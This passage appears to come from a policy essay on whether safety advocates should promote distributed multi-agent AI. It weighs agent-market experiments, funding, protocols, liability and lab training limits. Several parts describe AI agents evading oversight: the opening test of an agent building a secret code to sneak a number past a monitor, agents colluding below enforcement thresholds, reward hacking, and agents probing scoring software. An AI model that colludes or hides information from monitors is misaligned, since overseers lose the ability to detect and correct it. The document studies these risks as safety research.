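In a more reassuring test, one agent tried to set up a secret code with another so it could send a number past a monitor that blocked anything numerical. It failed in all ten attempts. Its hints were either so obvious that the monitor stopped them or so vague that the other agent couldn't understand them. However, both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the result is weak evidence about what stronger models could do.

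Huang and colleagues conclude that instructions are often not enough, and they recommend auditing, rules against collusion and rewards for honest reporting. The written ban in the *Institutional AI* experiment also failed, which supports their conclusion about instructions.

### What people have built

Parts of an agent market exist as working software. *GHIssueMarket* (Fouad and Maia, 2024) describes a sandbox where programming agents pay each other to fix software problems. An agent announces a problem, others bid to fix it, and the auction favours low bids. Each agent runs in its own isolated container, sends messages over a private network and pays in test-network Bitcoin, which has no value. Agents can also ask a language model about the market's history.

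Fouad and Maia built this to run experiments, and their paper sets out the hypotheses they planned to test. One is that competition will lower the average cost of fixing a problem, but research on pricing programs gives reason to doubt that. The design doesn't include bonds or reputations, so it is better suited to testing bidding and payment than safety.

Evidence for the main mechanisms in agent-market proposals varies a good deal:

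| Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Escrow and claims for damages | Working software, tested on recorded agent runs (Hua and colleagues) |
| Fines and suspensions | Simulated market with two firms (*Institutional AI*) |
| Fees for using a shared resource | Simulated queue with three agents (Huang and colleagues) |
| Auctions with small payments | Working sandbox, with experiments planned (Fouad and Maia) |
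| Larger budgets for agents that pass audits | Proposal (*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*) |
| Circuit breakers and capability caps | Proposal (Tomašev and colleagues) |

Circuit breakers and capability caps matter most for severe risks, but they have the least evidence behind them. Evidence from two firms choosing how much to produce can't show whether these controls would work in an emergency.

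### Play money and missing owners

Nobody in these experiments could lose real money, and the simulated agents had no owners. The agents may respond to a number in a prompt whether or not it represents real money, but the market proposal relies on owners protecting their money by choosing safer agents or watching them more closely. The simulations show only how a model reacts to reading that it has lost money, which is one of the ways the proposal could work and perhaps not the most important.

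The agents were also weaker than those the proposal is meant for. The collusion experiment used small, fast models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several of the other tests used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. A more capable agent might understand fines better and avoid them by behaving well, as deterrence theory assumes. It might also be better at finding violations that nobody can detect, in which case it could obey the rules that overseers can enforce and break the others.

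Agents had little chance to find gaps in the monitoring during the experiments, because the notices listed the kinds of behaviour monitored but not the thresholds. The researchers accept that agents could learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and they want to test the rules against deliberate attempts to do so. They also suggest training agents on fines and warnings, which could make compliance more reliable. But if the detector misses a way for agents to jointly cut output, this training would reward them for finding it, which is a form of reward hacking.

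*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, discusses what such simulations can prove. It sets out five stages of research: identify a risk, propose a cause, produce the risk in a simulation, test a remedy there, and compare the results with evidence from real systems. It gives governing colluding agents as an example of the fourth stage. In the fifth, it is hard to tell whether a simulated market resembles a real one, because language models are opaque and partly random. The paper recommends changing one feature at a time, such as the order of moves or how much agents remember, to find out what produces a result.

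The most useful change to tests of market rules would be to give the agents a reason to beat the rules. One group of capable agents could read the full rulebook, including its thresholds, and earn more for collusion that the enforcement program missed. The researchers could then revise the rules and repeat the test, judging success by what customers paid. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this test would be realistic, since the agents involved seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their scoring software worked.

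## Whether advocates could change the path

Advocates change the path of development only if developers would otherwise have done something else. A grant for a better orchestrator changes little if three companies were about to release one anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a campaign, so advocates have to estimate it to judge the campaign's effect.

### Why Christiano wouldn't speed up agents

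In his 2023 essay defending language-model agents, Christiano tentatively guessed that improving them did more good than harm. But he called deliberately accelerating them for the sake of safety a very "unleveraged approach" and said he would strongly discourage it, because capabilities researchers, who work on making AI more powerful, would already be looking for the same improvements and using them.

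He had some history to support this. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that having a model write out its reasoning helps. Several groups also independently developed agent software like AutoGPT, and this software became popular before it worked well. When ideas are this easy to come up with, one more inventor who cares about safety probably makes them appear only slightly sooner.

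A commenter suggested that nobody needs to promote language-model agents if they are clearly the easiest route to powerful AI, but that advocates should try to put them ahead if a less safe route looks about as easy. The commenter knew of no such rival in 2023. The main rival now is the same kind of agent trained much more heavily for results, so a campaign for "language-model agents" would no longer distinguish the safer route from the riskier one.

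### Days now and days later

Christiano worried that companies were spending billions on models and perhaps only millions on the software that turns them into agents. Cheap improvements to that software would then go unmade, and AI could suddenly become much more capable once companies started to invest in them. Making some of those improvements early would leave fewer for later.

He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress enough to give back half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He thought later days would be worth about twice as much, because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones. Write $b$ for the number of days returned and $v$ for the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net value of the acceleration, measured in present days, is

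$$bv - 1.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, the result is zero. His range for $b$ gives results from −1 to +0.8. He thought $v$ might be higher for policy, since governments seem to respond mainly to what AI can already do. If $v$ were 4, his central estimate would be a gain of one day.

This calculation leaves out any safety advantage agents have over larger models, so he could be neutral about the timing and still slightly favour better agents.

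The calculation probably looks worse today. The returned half-day depended on agents being neglected. Christiano noted that accelerating an area with heavy investment gives back less time, possibly a negative amount, and companies now invest heavily in agents. Some of the valuable later days may also have arrived, since researchers are already studying real failures like the attack on Hugging Face. If $b$ had fallen to 0.2 and $v$ to 1.5, accelerating agents by a day would lose the equivalent of 0.7 days.

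### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of the safer path by 1 percentage point, and that path carries 5 percentage points less risk of catastrophe. The campaign then lowers the overall risk by

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005,$$

or 0.05 percentage points. If the campaign also leads companies to deploy AI faster, and this raises the risk by 0.05 points, the benefit disappears. With a starting risk of 10%, the increase would be from 10% to 10.05%, which is far too small for anyone to measure.

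If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, reducing its probability by even 0.05 percentage points would prevent 4 million deaths on average. But nobody can tell whether the total effect is to lower that probability or raise it.

Doubt about which path is safer reduces the benefit further. If advocates see a 60% chance that distributed AI carries 5 points less risk and a 40% chance that it carries 5 points more, the expected advantage is only 1 point. The same campaign then lowers the risk by 0.01 points, and an even smaller side effect would cancel that reduction.

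### Research money and publication

Foundations, governments and AI companies decide which research to fund. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA invited proposals for work on the safety of interacting agents, offering up to 10 million dollars in total and up to 1 million dollars per grant. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, stronger systems for identity and reputation, and methods for monitoring groups of agents.

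The stated purpose of this work is to understand and control the risks, not to make distributed AI more common, but some of it could do both. For example, a reputation system that works across companies would make agent networks safer and more useful.

In *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the Cooperative AI Foundation names the Google DeepMind paper on patchwork AGI as one of the fund's inspirations. The foundation says that market forces will solve some of the problems and that the fund is for the rest. This is a good way to choose projects, because companies have strong reasons to pay for better orchestrators but less reason to study how their agents might collude with a competitor's.

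Researchers also decide what to publish, and Christiano was much more enthusiastic about this. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about what AI systems can do were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration. Developers already understand their systems fairly well, so he expected the information to change their behaviour less than that of governments and the public.

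Another commenter thought the most important question was whether people would have tried something anyway. Testing a design that developers are about to release seems useful, but publishing an improved version that nobody else would have built is harder to justify. Controlled tests of how much legibility reduces performance would probably be justified by this standard. If they showed that a model performs almost as well with readable notes as with an opaque memory, some developers might switch to readable notes without any campaign.

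### Protocols that companies already want

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024, and Google Cloud introduced Agent2Agent in 2025. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such protocols may do as much to produce general intelligence in a network of agents as improvements in the agents. Advocates might therefore be able to bring about distributed AI effectively by promoting these protocols, but this would also bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

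Companies that promote these protocols have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic and Google sell access to models, and agents that hire other agents usually use more tokens. Google also rents out computing power that other firms can use to run their agents. The protocols would therefore probably spread without help from safety advocates, though the companies' commercial interest doesn't make the safety arguments wrong.

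The protocols don't necessarily favour distributed systems either, since the Model Context Protocol makes a single powerful model more useful too.

Advocates could add more by working on features that companies might neglect. A protocol could require each message to identify the agent's owner and include the user's original request. It could also require agents to pass on any stop order to every agent that has received part of the job. The companies that maintain and adopt the protocols would have to agree, and some of the benefit would go to people who aren't their customers.

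### Buyers, insurers and courts

A hospital group can refuse to buy an AI system unless the group can test the system's parts separately and read the messages between them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that common safety standards would help buyers, insurers and investors put a price on risks they can't currently assess. They don't give an example of a buyer that has used its purchasing power this way.

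Buyers are also more likely to demand protection for themselves than for strangers. And nobody outside Anthropic buys the work of the 30,000 agents on its research platform, so customers have little direct influence over the systems that help build the next model.

Legislators and courts decide who pays for harm, and insurers decide whom to cover. Tomašev and colleagues also mention "regulatory markets", in which governments license private auditors and insurers that compete to check whether companies meet public safety goals. California has taken a step in this direction. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), in September the governor signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independently evaluating and auditing AI systems.

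However, liability could make distributed systems less attractive. Suppose agents from four firms could together cause a loss of 10 million dollars, and a court could make any of the firms pay all of it. If each firm insures itself fully, they buy 40 million dollars of cover for one possible loss. Making the orchestrator's owner solely liable would avoid this, but that owner would then have a reason to run all the agents itself, which could leave fewer owners when advocates wanted many.

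### What the 2026 rules cover

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for binding national rules. Lehane (2026) called for "capability-based" regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. According to the Business Times, the requirements OpenAI wants include testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. These would apply to the most advanced systems because of what they can do, not how developers built them.

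A rule like this could treat both designs fairly if regulators tested whole systems. Current rules mostly concern individual models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act classify as especially powerful. Such rules could unintentionally encourage distribution, because a company might split up its system to avoid the tests.

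Guidance on agents deals more directly with how they interact. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI warns that coordination between agents can have unpredictable and cascading effects. China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. These are measures for controlling agents after someone has decided to build them, not recommendations that developers choose a team of agents over a single model.

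### Decisions inside laboratories

Company leaders have the most direct control over training, and several decisions in 2026 show that they will sometimes accept delays. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

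These were temporary pauses and extra safeguards, and neither company promised to build a different kind of system. But the monitoring suggests what a worried developer will pay for. A 20% increase in computing costs is much smaller than the roughly threefold increase in tokens that a centralised team can require.

On 28 September, OpenAI went further and proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this would ideally be a safety case, a detailed argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company treats that standard as a goal.

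The journalist 卜 describes the guidelines in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. A staff member from another team writes a dissenting report, and senior leaders then review the case. The reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. 卜 describes no requirement about whether a system is distributed or integrated.

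A requirement like this could still influence that choice. Let $k_D$ and $k_I$ be the costs of building a distributed and an integrated system with the same abilities, and $e_D$ and $e_I$ the costs of convincing reviewers that each is safe. A developer who cares only about cost will choose the distributed system when

$$k_D + e_D < k_I + e_I.$$

If readable messages make a system's safety easier to demonstrate, strict reviewers would favour legible designs even without a rule about architecture. But the developer of a team of agents would also have to show that the agents don't collude or share the same blind spots, so $e_D$ could be higher. Advocates of strict evidence wouldn't have to settle whether it is in advance, although they would need reviewers who could recognise a bad argument.

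For now, the reviewers who can stop the company's training also work for it. OpenAI's guidelines let its internal oversight bodies see the documents and give auditors enough access to check them, but outside advocates have no veto.

### A limit on models but not on teams

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they wouldn't cross until they could monitor AI much better. As an example of a suitable milestone, he gave developing a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and its president, Brockman, then made a similar proposal for the whole industry. They wanted the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, 2026, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence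 to preserve human control*). InfoCom says OpenAI wants the standards to cover different technical approaches, and that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them.

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Lower values mean better predictions. Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. If $L$ is a model's total prediction error on a passage and $N$ is the number of tokens, the logarithm of its perplexity is

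$$\frac{L}{N}.$$

Suppose two models have a total error of 91 on the same passage. One divides the passage into 130 tokens, for an error of 0.70 per token, and the other divides it into 182, for an error of 0.50. They predict the passage equally well, but only the second appears to have passed the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities. Developers could correct for this by measuring error per word or character on the same text.

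A more serious gap is that perplexity misses improvements from techniques like step-by-step reasoning, which Pachocki acknowledges, according to InfoCom. It would also miss improvements from better scaffolding or a larger team. In Christiano's terms, a limit on perplexity restrains the strength of the model but not the quality of the software around it. Developers who reached the limit would have a strong reason to build better teams, probably stronger than any advocates could give them.

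They would also have a reason to train the same models harder for results, since perplexity doesn't measure success at long tasks. The limit could therefore encourage both the kind of system Christiano thought safest and the kind of training he worried about. Pachocki wants to use other measurements as well, and the choice of measurements matters a great deal to advocates of legible parts.

Whoever writes the common standards will make many of these choices. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. Advocates may find it easier to influence one standards body than three companies' research plans, although the companies would presumably control that body too.

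### Precedents outside and inside AI

Solar power is a successful case of promoting a safer substitute. From 2000, Germany guaranteed solar producers a price well above the market rate for their electricity, and other countries introduced similar schemes. As production grew, panels became much cheaper. It is hard to say how much of this fall in price the subsidies caused, but they created demand when solar power couldn't compete without them.

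The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more cautionary precedent. Governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. Some of the most common substitutes, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so countries agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well. The campaign achieved its main goal by promoting a technology with a different hazard, and critics of distributed AI fear that safety advocates would do the same.

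In both cases, governments used money or law to change what companies did, and officials could measure the result in units of electricity or tonnes of a chemical. Advocates of distributed AI have no such measure. A company could give one model twenty names, call it a team of twenty agents, and collect a subsidy meant for distributed systems.

The closest precedent inside AI is probably the testing of models for dangerous abilities. The testing project that Christiano helped start became METR. Leading companies later adopted safety policies that included such tests, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies also set conditions for halting development. The companies had their own reasons for doing this, so METR doesn't deserve all the credit. But its staff had developed methods that companies could use with the models they were already building, which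 is a much smaller request than asking them to build something else.

### Narrower aims

Advocates could make similarly small requests about legibility. Companies already try to follow a norm against grading a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. If the program that assigns rewards has access to the reasoning, training may teach the model to write what earns a high score and leave out what an overseer needs to know.

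OpenAI accidentally broke this norm while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Since both competitors seem to have broken the norm by accident, advocates could push for automatic checks that stop a training run when a grader receives the model's reasoning.

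This norm works for a single model as well as a team, so it would remain useful if integrated systems became dominant. But it wouldn't protect everything overseers might want to read. The opaque memory that helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3 could stay opaque even if no grader saw the model's written reasoning.

Limiting end-to-end training, as Cotton-Barratt proposed, would do more about the source of the danger but would require companies to give up more. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to make the training safer instead, for example by using agents to find and repair flawed training environments. Companies might accept a condition more readily than a fixed limit. They could agree to stop training for results whenever a model became too hard to monitor, and resume once they had fixed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company already evaluates how well it can monitor models during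 training, so it has at least some of the measurements this would require.

Rules for how agents interact don't require companies to change what they build either. Anthropic's service for running agents already limits how many can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate work. To compare such rules with steering, suppose there is a 50% chance that large networks of agents will emerge, and that good rules would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points if they did. The expected reduction is

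$$0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$$

percentage points, the same as in the earlier example of steering. These numbers are invented too, but this benefit doesn't depend on making networks more likely, or on knowing whether they are safer than integrated systems.

Good rules might also encourage companies to deploy agents sooner, which would offset some of the benefit. Advocates could limit this effect by focusing on protections that companies have little commercial reason to develop, such as ways to detect collusion between agents with different owners.
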